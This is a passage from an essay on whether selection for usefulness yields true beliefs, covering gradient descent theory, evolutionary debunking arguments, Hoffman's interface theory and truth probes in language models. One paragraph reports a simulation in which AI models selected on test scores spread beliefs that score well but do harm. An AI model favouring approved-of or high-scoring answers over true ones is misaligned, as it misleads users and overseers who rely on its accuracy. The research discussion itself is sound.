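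But gradient descent can stop at a point where the loss is flat and still high. Suppose a network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a* × *b*. If the target is 1 and the loss is (*ab* − 1)², then at *a* = *b* = 0 both slopes are zero and training stops with a loss of 1, although *a* = *b* = 1 would give a loss of 0. Jason Lee and colleagues showed in 2016 that gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at a point like this one, where the loss decreases in some direction. It can still end at a *local minimum*, where every small change raises the loss even though some distant setting would give a lower one.

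Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent brings the training loss of a network with one hidden layer to zero if the network is wide enough, the loss is the squared error, the parameters start at random values of a suitable size, the steps are small, and no two training inputs are multiples of each other. In such a wide network, each parameter has to move only slightly to produce the necessary change in output, so the effect of changing a parameter stays almost the same throughout training. The errors on the training examples then shrink by a roughly constant factor at each step. The required width grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, so it is enormous even for a thousand examples, though later proofs require much less.

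Gradient methods still fail on some problems where the labels are perfect and a small network could represent the answer. Suppose somebody secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of 50 binary digits, then labels each string "odd" if it has an odd number of 1s in those positions and "even" otherwise. This rule is a *parity function*, and there are 2⁵⁰ of them. By the calculation used for the perfect mango rule, 766 random examples are enough for 99 per cent certainty that any parity function that fits them all has a risk of at most 5 per cent. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a function with a risk that low must be the right one. A computer can find that function almost instantly by solving a set of equations.

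Gradient descent does badly because the slope hardly depends on which positions are the secret ones. The labels from any two parity functions are uncorrelated, so the slope can't be noticeably correlated with more than a few of the 2⁵⁰ possibilities. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). The secret typically changes the slope by about 2⁻²⁵ of the size of the network's own gradients, or 3 parts in 100 million, which is less than the rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

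Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that this limit doesn't apply to every kind of gradient training. They constructed a network with specially chosen starting parameters on which gradient descent, using a few examples at a time, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including the one that solves the equations. Their construction stops working if each step averages over a large enough batch of examples. Engineers also don't start their networks from such parameters.

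Parity is an extreme case, because someone who knows 49 of 50 secret positions still does no better than guessing. In most practical problems, partial knowledge reduces error, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. But parity is a counterexample to premise 2 for ordinary gradient training. The learner measures its errors against the truth, the truth is in its hypothesis space, and a few hundred examples distinguish it from every other hypothesis, yet the corrections don't bring the learner closer to it.

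### Fitting labels that mean nothing

The PAC bound was supposed to control the remaining error, the estimation error, but it is useless for large networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the bound only limits the difference between training error and risk to less than 1,489 percentage points, even though the difference can never exceed 100.

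In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested whether gradient descent reaches only a small part of this space, in which case a better bound would apply. They trained ordinary image networks on standard sets of photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but with ten equally common categories they were bound to be wrong about 90 per cent of the time on new images. The same networks did well on new images when they learned from the real labels. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a learner confined to a small set of hypotheses couldn't have fitted random labels, so a small hypothesis space can't explain why the networks succeed on real ones.

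Statisticians often make a flexible model generalise by *regularisation*, which penalises complicated solutions during training. When Zhang's team turned off several common forms of it, the networks still did nearly as well on new images.

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found another exception to the classical theory. As they enlarged a model, its error on new cases first fell and then rose, as the theory predicts, until the model was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. When they enlarged it further, the error fell again.

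None of this contradicts the theorems, which state when a guarantee is available, not when a learner will succeed. Noisy labels can make such a guarantee impossible. If a random 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, no rule can predict new labels with less than 10 per cent error. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so its error on new labels is at least 10 percentage points higher, however large the sample.

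Engineers can still measure how well a finished network does by testing it on new examples that played no part in training or choosing it. The network is then a single fixed hypothesis, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with *N* = 1, and 1,060 examples are enough to estimate its risk to within 5 points with 99 per cent confidence, however many parameters it has. This guarantee is strong, but it comes from the test and would hold just as well if the parameters were chosen at random.

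### Solutions that training cannot tell apart

Many networks fit the training data equally well, yet gradient descent usually finds one that generalises. The most popular explanation is that it is biased towards simple solutions. A model with two parameters shows one form this bias can take.

Suppose the model predicts the sweetness of a mango as *a* × softness + *b* × yellowness. In the training data, softness and yellowness are always equal, and sweetness is always twice their value. Every pair of parameters with *a* + *b* = 2 gives zero loss. If training starts from *a* = *b* = 0, the slopes of the loss with respect to *a* and *b* are always the same, so both parameters rise together and stop at 1. Of all the zero-loss solutions, this one has the smallest *a*² + *b*². Zhang's team noted that gradient descent tends to find such small solutions in linear models generally.

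Now suppose that only softness affects sweetness, so the true values are *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. The trained model is still exactly right about every mango from the original source. But for a hard yellow mango, with a softness of 0 and a yellowness of 1, it predicts a sweetness of 1 when the true value is 0. More training won't help. The loss depends only on the sum of *a* and *b*, so gradient descent never changes their difference.

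Which solution is smallest also depends on the units. If the shopper records softness in numbers ten times as large, gradient descent relies almost entirely on softness and predicts a sweetness of 0.02 for the hard yellow mango. This prediction is nearly right, but only because of the scale she happened to use.

Sterkenburg and colleagues make a general version of this objection. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole hypothesis space, and a theorem connects it with generalisation. The newer explanations rest on the simplicity of individual solutions, for example their small parameters, and on the assumption that simple solutions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem supports this assumption, and that whether a single hypothesis counts as simple depends on the language that describes it. "Grue" raises the same difficulty for the inference that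 all emeralds are green.

Andrew Gordon Wilson defends the older theory in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Some of its bounds let the learner give every hypothesis a weight before seeing the data, as long as the weights add up to no more than 1. The gap between training error and risk is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√[(ln(1/*w*) + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m*]

for a hypothesis of weight *w*. A huge hypothesis space does no harm if training ends at a hypothesis with a large weight. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 5 points if *w* is at least 2⁻³⁵³, which is the weight of a hypothesis that somebody could describe in 353 bits using a code fixed in advance.

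Wilson's argument answers the claim that the old bounds must be useless for large networks, but it doesn't fully answer Sterkenburg and his co-authors, because the formula holds for any weights, including ones that favour very complicated hypotheses. Putting most of the weight on simple hypotheses gives a useful bound only if simple hypotheses fit the data, which depends on the world.

Machine-learning researchers call a training problem *underspecified* if it has several solutions that do equally well on data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random elements of the training. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on standard test questions. But on questions such as whether "the lawyer visited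 the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer", the scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The usual training and test data gave almost no evidence of which versions had learned to take account of word order, so neither the loss nor the test score could distinguish them.

### When the source changes

An error that never affects the loss does no harm within the original source, but it matters when the source changes, which machine-learning researchers call *distribution shift*. Suppose the shopper's rule has a risk of 5 per cent at her usual market, and she moves to one where 80 per cent of the mangoes come from the same growers and 20 per cent are of a kind she has never seen. She will misjudge 5 per cent of the familiar mangoes and possibly all of the others, so her risk could reach 0.8 × 5 + 20 = 24 per cent. If all the mangoes are unfamiliar, it could reach 100 per cent.

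More data from the old market can reduce the 5 per cent, but not the 20. A larger test set from the old market cannot reveal the problem either, because it contains none of the new mangoes.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a less pessimistic bound in 2010, which adds two terms to the old risk. The first measures how differently the hypotheses in the space can behave on the two sources, so changes that make no difference to any hypothesis don't raise it. The shopper can estimate this term by looking at mangoes from the new market without tasting them. The second is the lowest combined risk that any single rule can achieve on the two sources. If yellow mangoes are sweet at one market and sour at the other, no rule based on colour can do well at both, and she can't find this out without tasting some from the new market.

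When people act on what they have learned, they can also change the distribution the data came from, an objection Sterkenburg attributes to Kelly. If enough shoppers judge mangoes by colour, growers have a reason to turn hard mangoes yellow before selling them, which would make the colour rule less accurate.

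## Whether selection for usefulness produces true beliefs

The shopper could correct her rule because she had tasted the mangoes in her sample. Natural selection doesn't compare beliefs with facts in this way. An animal's beliefs affect how many offspring it leaves only through its actions, so two beliefs that cause the same actions do equally well, even if one is true and the other false. The same is true of any process that selects on outcomes, including training that rewards a language model for answers people approve of.

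Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of AI models in which those with higher test scores were more likely to reproduce. Each model held a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a separate value to the world. When scores and values were unrelated, a quarter of the available beliefs scored well but did harm, and selection raised their share to about 35 per cent. False beliefs that score well could spread in the same way, though the simulation is very simple and modelled the beliefs' value to the world rather than their truth.

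### A predator and a fence

Suppose a forager hears a rustle in the grass, and that rustles like this come from a predator 5 per cent of the time. She loses 1 unit of energy by running away and would lose 100 if caught. If she stays, her expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so she should run. She will run whenever her *credence*, or degree of belief, that a predator is there is above 1 per cent. An accurate forager, with a credence of 5 per cent, runs, and so does a fearful one who is certain that every rustle is a predator. The fearful forager is wrong 19 times out of 20, but both lose 1 unit each time, so selection favours neither.

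At night the chance of a predator is also 5 per cent, but both foragers are asleep and can't run. They can build a fence before sleeping, which means they lose 10 but avoid losing 100 if a predator comes. The accurate forager doesn't build it, because she expects to lose only 5 without it. The fearful one builds it every night and loses 10, so selection now works against the false belief.

These two decisions still leave a lot of room, because anyone with a credence between 0.01 and 0.10 runs from the rustle and does without the fence. Suppose the foragers also face a precaution that costs 4, which they should take, and one that costs 6, which they shouldn't. Then only credences between 0.04 and 0.06 lead to the right choice every time. If a precaution is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 100, a forager with credence *q* loses, on average,

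50 × (*q* − 0.05)²

more per decision than the accurate forager. The fearful forager loses about 45 units more, but someone with a credence of 0.06 loses only 0.005 more. Varied decisions therefore make large errors very costly, while small ones still cost almost nothing.

All this assumes that the foragers know how great a loss capture would be. Suppose a reckless forager is certain that a predator is there but thinks the loss would be only 5. She runs from the rustle, doesn't build the fence, and agrees with the accurate forager about every other precaution, because her 1 × 5 equals the accurate forager's 0.05 × 100. A bet would reveal the difference in their beliefs. She would give up to 10 units of food for a promise of 10 units if a predator is there, though the promise is worth only 0.5.

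Some errors in belief would survive even if the believer had to bet on them. One forager might accurately put the probability of a predator at 0.05, while another puts it at 0.5. If the second forager values outcomes with a predator present at a tenth of their real worth, and outcomes without one at 1.9 times their real worth, the two will always make the same choices, because their choices depend only on probability multiplied by value. We can therefore infer someone's beliefs from her behaviour only if we already know something about her values.

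### Plantinga on evolved minds

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used this freedom to argue that people who believe in evolution but not in God have a reason to distrust their own minds. In an example from 1993, a prehistoric man called Paul would like a tiger to eat him. Whenever he sees one he runs away, because he thinks this tiger probably won't eat him and he hopes to find a better one. He survives as well as someone who fears tigers. The argument goes roughly like this:

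1. Natural selection acts on beliefs only through behaviour.
2. Many combinations of false beliefs and odd desires produce the same behaviour as true beliefs and ordinary desires.
3. So if our minds evolved and no God guided the process, the probability that they are reliable is low, or nobody can say what it is.
4. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to doubt everything she believes.
5. That includes her belief that our minds evolved without God, so she can't rationally hold it.

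The weakest step in the argument is from the existence of these combinations to their probability. Paul's desire and his belief cancel out only when he meets a tiger. He would need other matching errors for cliffs, fires and poisonous berries, and it is not obvious how a mind that forms all these beliefs with the same few mechanisms would produce them. The errors of the forager with a credence of 0.5 cancel everywhere, but only as long as the real chance of a predator stays the same. If predators become more common, her values have to change along with her beliefs.

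Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, reply that having true beliefs is how a mind increases fitness, so it is a mistake to ask whether selection favours truth or fitness. They give the example of frogs that signal to each other by waving a leg. Biologists can ask whether selection favoured leg-waving because it is quiet or because noise doesn't drown it out. The second explanation is probably right, since leg-waving has evolved several times in species that live by loud, fast-running streams. But it would make no sense to ask whether leg-waving evolved because it works in noise or because it increases fitness, since working in noise is how it increases fitness.

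Their evidence is that thinking takes a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, so they argue that it must bring some large benefit, and they can't see what that would be other than true beliefs. They accept that evolved minds make many mistakes. Greater accuracy may take more energy than its benefits justify, and an animal that wants to miss fewer predators must accept more false alarms. In their view, an animal tracks the truth as well as possible if it gets as much relevant truth as its resources allow and no more error than necessary.

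They are right that truth and fitness don't conflict in general, but true belief is not the only means to fitness. A mind can instead set off the right action at the right time, as the fearful forager's does when she hears a rustle. Their definition is also lenient, since a creature could meet it and still be wrong about predators 19 times out of 20. The reply works best for beliefs that people use for many purposes, such as where the river is or how many children are in the camp. An error about these would do harm in too many ways for odd desires to cancel it out.

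Wilkins and Griffiths call a link between true belief and evolutionary success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle that the emperor Constantine won in 312, supposedly because his Christian beliefs were true. Scientific beliefs have no direct link of this kind, because true beliefs about quantum particles, for example, played no part in our ancestors' survival and reproduction. But people can use their everyday abilities to check scientific methods and data, and to discover their own illusions and common mistakes in reasoning. The defence of everyday beliefs therefore extends indirectly to science.

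### Moral and religious beliefs

Charles Darwin remarked that if people grew up in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Sharon Street turned this kind of thought into an argument against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. In outline, her argument of 2006 is:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, for example by making them care more about their own children than about strangers.
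2. Either this influence had something to do with the moral truths that realists believe in, or it didn't.
3. If it didn't, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our moral beliefs were mostly true.
4. If it did, then presumably our ancestors did better because they recognised moral truths. But there is a simpler explanation, which is that their moral judgements made them act in ways that left more offspring, whether or not the judgements were true.
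5. So realists have no good account of how we could know moral truths, and we should reject realism.

Wilkins and Griffiths largely agree, because biologists can explain why people have moral beliefs without mentioning moral facts. But they point out that the argument doesn't undermine other accounts of morality. If moral judgements express a commitment to a norm, for instance, or if moral truth depends on human attitudes, there are no independent moral facts that our evolved beliefs could fail to match.

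Realists reply that if well-being is good, natural selection would have led people to believe this, because those who looked after themselves and their group were more likely to survive. Evolution would then have given people many true moral beliefs, even though it never selected those beliefs for being true.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, objects that this relies on a moral belief to defend the reliability of moral beliefs. It is like an astrologer defending her horoscopes by saying she read in the stars that they are reliable. If we have good reason to think an instrument is unreliable, we need to check its readings against something else, and Koon argues that we have nothing else to check our moral judgements against.

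This demand would also undermine everyday beliefs if it applied to them, since everything biologists know about the evolution of eyes depends on observations made by sight. Koon applies it only where there is already independent evidence of unreliability. The debate therefore depends on whether evolution gives us such evidence about morality, and I think moral and everyday beliefs do differ here. Nobody can explain why foragers came to believe in predators without mentioning predators, but the usual explanation of why parents think they should care for their children doesn't involve any moral truth.

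Critics also say that the argument undermines itself, because it relies on principles about what people ought to believe, and our sense of those principles presumably evolved as well. Koon answers, among other things, that this leads to a contradiction only for someone who is a realist about such principles. An opponent of moral realism can avoid the problem by rejecting realism about these principles too.

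Religious beliefs are more vulnerable to evolutionary debunking, according to Wilkins and Griffiths. On one theory, people evolved to suspect an agent behind every important event because missing a real one was dangerous, and so they came to believe in invisible agents too. On another, religious commitments are hard to fake and so show who belongs to the group. Both theories would explain religious belief equally well if every religion were false. Believers who reply that God used these processes to make himself known are assuming the belief in question, as the realist does in appealing to well-being. Wilkins and Griffiths add that an evolutionary explanation doesn't weaken any independent reasons someone has to believe in God.

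### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that even perception does not track the truth. In his *interface theory* of perception, he compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide how the machine works.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez illustrates Hoffman's model with an animal that chooses between bananas. Their colours run from green through yellow to black, and the yellow ones are the most nutritious. The animal's eyes can send only four signals, and it always picks the banana with the highest-ranking signal. In a "truthful" strategy, the signals have to preserve the order of the colours, so the highest one must cover yellow bananas and everything darker, and the animal sometimes chooses a rotten banana over a slightly green one. The best truthful strategy earns 0.48 on average,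 where a perfect banana is worth 1. The best interface strategy earns 0.67 by reserving the highest signal for yellow bananas and using the same low signal for very green and very black ones.

Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues gave a general version of the argument in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They assume that an animal receives a signal which is compatible with several states of the world, and they compare two ways of using it:

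- The *truth* strategy works out which state is most probable given the signal, and then acts on the payoff in that state.
- The *fitness-only* strategy multiplies the payoff in each state by the probability of that state given the signal, adds up the results, and acts on the total.

The fitness-only strategy never does worse on average, because it maximises the expected payoff by definition. The theorem gives a lower limit on how often it does strictly better. Among all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the proportion for which it wins is at least

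(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of different signals. For 11 signals this is 80 per cent, and for 101 signals it is 98 per cent.

The rustle in the grass shows why the truth strategy loses. The most probable state is that there is no predator, so an animal using the truth strategy stays where it is and loses 5 on average. An animal using the fitness-only strategy takes the 5 per cent chance of a predator into account, so it runs and loses 1. The accurate forager also runs, because she combines a correct credence with the payoffs, just as the fitness-only strategy does. The theorem shows that it is bad to treat the most probable state as certain, but it doesn't show any harm in knowing how probable the states are.

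So the winning strategy relies on probabilities of states of the world. Hoffman could fairly reply that the animal doesn't need to know them. Selection could leave it with a fixed table of how good each signal is on average, and an animal that follows the table needs no beliefs about predators. But the table would be right only because its entries reflected the real probabilities. It would also be useful only for the payoffs it was made for, so the animal would need another table for the decision about the fence.

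The percentages in the theorem also depend on counting all possible payoffs, much as Wolpert's average included all possible histories. Real payoffs may be more orderly. According to Martínez, Cailin O'Connor has argued that we have no good reason to assume payoffs bear little relation to the structure of the world.

### Perceptions with more than one use

Martínez accepts disorderly payoffs for the sake of argument and changes a different assumption. Some bark beetles choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In his model, the best smell has a strength of 0.2 if the bark is dark and 0.8 if it is light, and the two kinds of bark are equally common. The beetle's sense of smell can again send only four signals, but the beetle also sees the colour of the bark before it decides.

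If the signals track how good the smell would be on light bark, the beetle does badly on dark bark and earns 0.40 on average. If they are meant to track both payoffs at once, it earns 0.44. If they preserve the order of the smells from weak to strong, it earns 0.66, because it can wait until it knows the bark's colour and then choose the weakest signal on dark bark or the strongest on light bark. Preserving the order works best whenever the two best smells are more than about 0.15, or a little less, either side of the middle value of the scale. When the two payoff curves mostly overlap, an interface strategy does best again.

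This is a good counterexample to the claim that selection always favours interfaces, though it uses Hoffman's undemanding notion of truth. Four signals in the right order carry very little information about a smell, and none about whether the beetle perceives other features of the tree correctly.

The psychologist Barton Anderson argued in 2015 that learning within a lifetime pushes perception towards the truth even if evolution doesn't. Both too little and too much salt are bad for an animal. If its perceptions tracked only how good its salt level was, both conditions would feel the same, and it wouldn't know whether to eat more salt or less. Anderson concluded that an animal which adjusts its behaviour has to perceive the amount of salt, not just how good that amount is for it.

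Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *Probing the interface theory of perception*, replied that they knew of no theorem or evidence that payoffs shape learning less than they shape evolution. An animal can try an action, notice whether things get better or worse, and continue or reverse course. It can learn that eggs are good for it and that poison ivy is bad for it without perceiving vitamins. They also pointed to megapodes, birds that live independently from the day they hatch and so manage with their evolved senses.

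Hoffman and colleagues are right that learning from rewards is another way of selecting for usefulness, so it has no special connection with truth. The megapode example is weaker evidence, because an innate sense could still track the amount of salt. Anderson is right that an animal that can tell "too little" from "too much" will waste less time on trial and error. But it would do just as well with one feeling that made it seek salt and another that made it avoid it. His example shows that perception has to preserve the distinctions that matter for action, which is less than he claimed.

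Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, add that payoffs change. They imagine sparrows that feed on worms. If the worms evolve to be smaller, a sparrow whose perceptions only track the old payoffs will keep looking for the same number of worms, while one that perceives their size can look for more. In their model, the amounts of two resources rise and fall in regular cycles slightly out of step, and the payoff depends on both the total and the gap between the cycles. One species starts with exact knowledge of the initial payoff, while another roughly tracks how plentiful each resource is. The first does better initially, but the second overtakes it as conditions change, even though both store the same amount of information.

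The comparison is rather unfair to the interface strategy because it gives the strategy no chance to adjust. If the worms shrank over thousands of generations, selection could adjust the sparrows' perceptions along the way. The model therefore supports accurate perception only where conditions change faster than selection can adjust an interface. Angelucci and colleagues describe the model as a sketch.

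Dalla Riva's preprint *Between Interface and Truth* gives the most general treatment. It starts from a simulation by Berke and colleagues, who found in 2022 that accurate perception won when organisms used the same perceptions for many tasks, but offered no proof. Dalla Riva considers an animal that sorts states of the world into a limited number of percepts and uses the same sorting for every task. The animal must estimate the payoff in each task from the percept alone.

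Suppose that there are four kinds of fruit, which may be sweet or sour and may or may not have wasps on them. If the animal only has to judge taste, two percepts are enough, and it loses nothing by confusing fruit with wasps and fruit without. If it also has to avoid stings, it needs four. It never needs to distinguish fruit in a way that makes no difference to any task. Dalla Riva proves that this holds in general: a way of sorting has no avoidable loss if and only if it never puts two states together that some task the animal might face treats differently. If two states with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ do share a percept, the loss is

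*p*₁*p*₂/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) × the average squared difference between their payoffs

so confusing two states is cheap if one of them is rare or if their payoffs are usually similar.

Hoffman's result is then the special case with one task. Even in that case, an animal with enough percepts loses nothing by perceiving more than it needs, so accurate perception is at a disadvantage only when the animal has too few percepts.

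Dalla Riva also simulated evolving populations with 11 states, 11 percepts and six kinds of task. With tasks that separated every pair of states clearly, about 63 per cent of the population ended up distinguishing all the states. With the next most varied kind of task it was about 17 per cent, and with the other four it was close to zero. The result depended on how strongly the tasks separated the two states that were hardest to tell apart, and hardly at all on the number of tasks in each generation. Average losses were very similar whether or not the populations perceived accurately, so good performance was poor evidence of accurate perception. The losses were similar because confusing nearly equivalent states increased the loss so little that mutations kept reintroducing the confusion.

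The theorem relies on the animal using the same percepts for every task. If it could have a separate set for each task, it could have a separate interface for each. The proof that populations approach the best sorting applies only to natural selection, and only to sortings that populations can reach by mutation. Dalla Riva says that the result about which sortings are best would also apply to a neural network, but that showing that gradient descent finds them would need different mathematics.

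Distinguishing states also doesn't require having true beliefs about them. An animal that had one percept for sweet fruit and another for sour would do equally well if we swapped the percepts and changed its responses to match. The theorem shows that the animal must have two different percepts, but not what either of them represents.

### What a competent agent must encode

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a related result in 2024 about agents that cope with change. They describe the environment as a set of variables that influence one another, and the agent makes a decision after being told how the environment has changed. If it makes the best possible decision under a wide enough range of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct which of the variables relevant to its payoff cause which, and with what probabilities. If its decisions are only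 close to the best possible, the reconstruction is approximate.

The proof is similar to the fence example. If we gradually raise the price of the fence, we can infer a forager's credence from the price at which she stops buying it. Richens and Everitt mix two changes to the environment in varying proportions and look for the proportion at which the agent's decision switches. A large number of these switching points determines the probabilities.

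In 2025 they and two colleagues proved a similar theorem about agents that pursue goals with many steps. Suppose a lever opens a gate 30 per cent of the time, and an agent can aim to open the gate either at most *k* times in 100 pulls or more than *k* times. An agent that always picks the goal it is more likely to achieve will switch from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches about 30. Anyone who watches it choose for different values of *k* can therefore estimate the chance that the lever works. The longer the goals and the more reliably the agent achieves them, the more accurate this estimate must be. An agent that only has to succeed at the next step may need no such estimate, because knowing which action is best may be enough.

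These theorems make the point about varied tasks precise. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have similarly suggested that language models might track the truth because doing so helps with many other goals. But the theorems' assumptions are demanding. The 2024 theorem requires that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, and that no single decision is best under every change. The 2025 theorem requires a finite, fully observable environment with fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. Neither theorem shows that training will produce an agent as competent as the theorem assumes.

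Both theorems also specify the agent's goals. Without this, its choices would reveal only probability multiplied by value, as with the forager whose credence was 0.5. The theorems show that the agent has a model of the world only in the sense that somebody could work one out from its behaviour. The agent might store this information in a form quite unlike a set of beliefs, and it might be badly wrong about anything that makes no difference to its goals.

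## What would count as a belief in a language model

The claim that the beliefs of gradient-trained models track the truth assumes that such models have beliefs. Some researchers doubt that they do, and those who take the idea seriously disagree about how to find out what the beliefs are.

### Whether a text predictor can believe anything

In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot". They argued that it strings words together based on how words combine in its training text, with no model of the world and no intent to communicate.

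Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguished the bare model, which assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, from the chatbot that engineers build around it. The bare model will complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned to with "the Shire". The first answer is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a novel, but the model is only predicting likely words in both cases. Shanahan allowed that the model stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but people who say Wikipedia knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda don't mean it literally. He argued that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world, and that the bare model has nothing to check its words against.

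In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) clarified that he hadn't ruled out beliefs in such systems. He asks when the word "belief" is apt, and it applies most naturally to creatures that can find things out. If you ask someone whether a pot is full, she can go and look. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't, but the word becomes more apt as engineers add cameras, web searches, the ability to run programs, or a robot's body. Many chatbots now search the web and run code, so his doubts apply less to them than to the systems of 2022.

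Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that the sceptics confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about making money, but her beliefs about companies help her do so. A model that learns only to predict text may likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict what people write. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that it must, since accurate beliefs are of little use in some environments, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that anyone who calls a model "just" a text predictor could as easily call it just a number cruncher.

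These replies show that "it doesn't track the truth" doesn't follow from "it was trained to predict text". They don't fully answer Shanahan's point about evidence, because a model could contain an accurate map of the world and never revise it. But training does revise a model in response to text, and information in a conversation can change its later answers. Whether that is enough depends on whether other people's writing counts as evidence from the world, as it must for most of what people believe about history.

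### Four conditions

Bets can reveal a person's beliefs, but they are hard to use with a language model because it can't collect winnings and nobody knows whether it would want them. Researchers can, however, read every number inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose four conditions for calling an internal pattern belief-like, each of which can be met to different degrees.

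| Condition | A pattern that passes | A pattern that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: it is mostly right about simple things the model should know | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false | It does no better than a coin on such statements |
| Coherence: its verdicts on related statements fit together | It gives one verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
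| Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects | The same method of reading it works for cities and for plants | It works for comparing numbers but not for locating cities |
| Use: the model relies on it in producing its output | If researchers switch "umbrellas keep people dry" to false, the model recommends a newspaper for the rain | Switching it changes nothing that the model writes |

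Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on settled and simple matters, so a model can still have false beliefs, as people do. Someone interpreting an unknown language likewise starts by assuming that its speakers are usually right about whether it is raining, and can then discover their mistakes about other things. But if a model must be mostly right about easy questions to have any beliefs at all, then its beliefs about easy questions are mostly true by definition, and only its beliefs about harder questions can test the argument about truth-tracking.

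The uniformity requirement, that a model represent truth the same way across subjects, is partly for researchers' convenience. A model might track the truth with a separate system for each subject, but researchers would then have no way to read its beliefs about a subject they hadn't yet studied.

### How a probe works

The usual way to look for such patterns is with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. A language model represents each piece of a text as a long list of numbers and recalculates the list in each of its layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each piece. Information flows only from earlier pieces to later ones, so the numbers at the end of a sentence are the only ones that can reflect all of it. Researchers build a probe as follows:

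1. They collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. They feed each statement to the model and record the numbers at its end, in one chosen layer.
3. They train the probe to predict the label from these numbers, without seeing the statement. A *linear* probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function from the Canberra example.
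4. They test it on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

The probe's weights define a *truth direction*. The further a statement's numbers lie in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

Training a probe is also error correction, with the researchers' labels as the signal. Suppose one of the model's numbers is +1 when the two names in a sentence belong together, like Paris and France, and −1 when they don't. For sentences of the form "Paris is in France", a probe could rely on this number and make no mistakes. But the same probe would be wrong about every sentence with a "not" in it. For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true but gets −1.

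### Why the early probes failed

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 statements covering six subjects, such as animals and inventions. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, and it usually did well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, with a seventh set of statements. They tried three late layers and kept the best of ten probes each time. These probes scored between 69 and 97 per cent on the subjects left out of their training.

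Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of them were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements on a new subject | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after further training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

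The further training included the original version of every test statement, as well as negated statements about the other subject. The probes still did badly, so they had probably learned something that was merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

More negations in the training data would probably help, but they wouldn't show whether a probe detects truth or common belief. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and most of these are also commonly believed and repeated in textbooks, so a probe that detected common belief would do just as well on them. It would go wrong on disputed questions, but researchers have no labels for those and couldn't detect the errors.

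Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method gives the probe a statement and its negation, and trains it to lower the loss

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities it assigns to the two. The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is near 0. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80 per cent. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple statements and their negations, the loss fell as low as 0.003, but accuracy stayed between 50 and 57 per cent. In two of the three layers, the probes gave almost every ordinary sentence a probability near 1 and almost every negated one a probability near 0. They had learned to spot the word "not". Their verdicts on each pair were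 consistent, but had almost nothing to do with truth.

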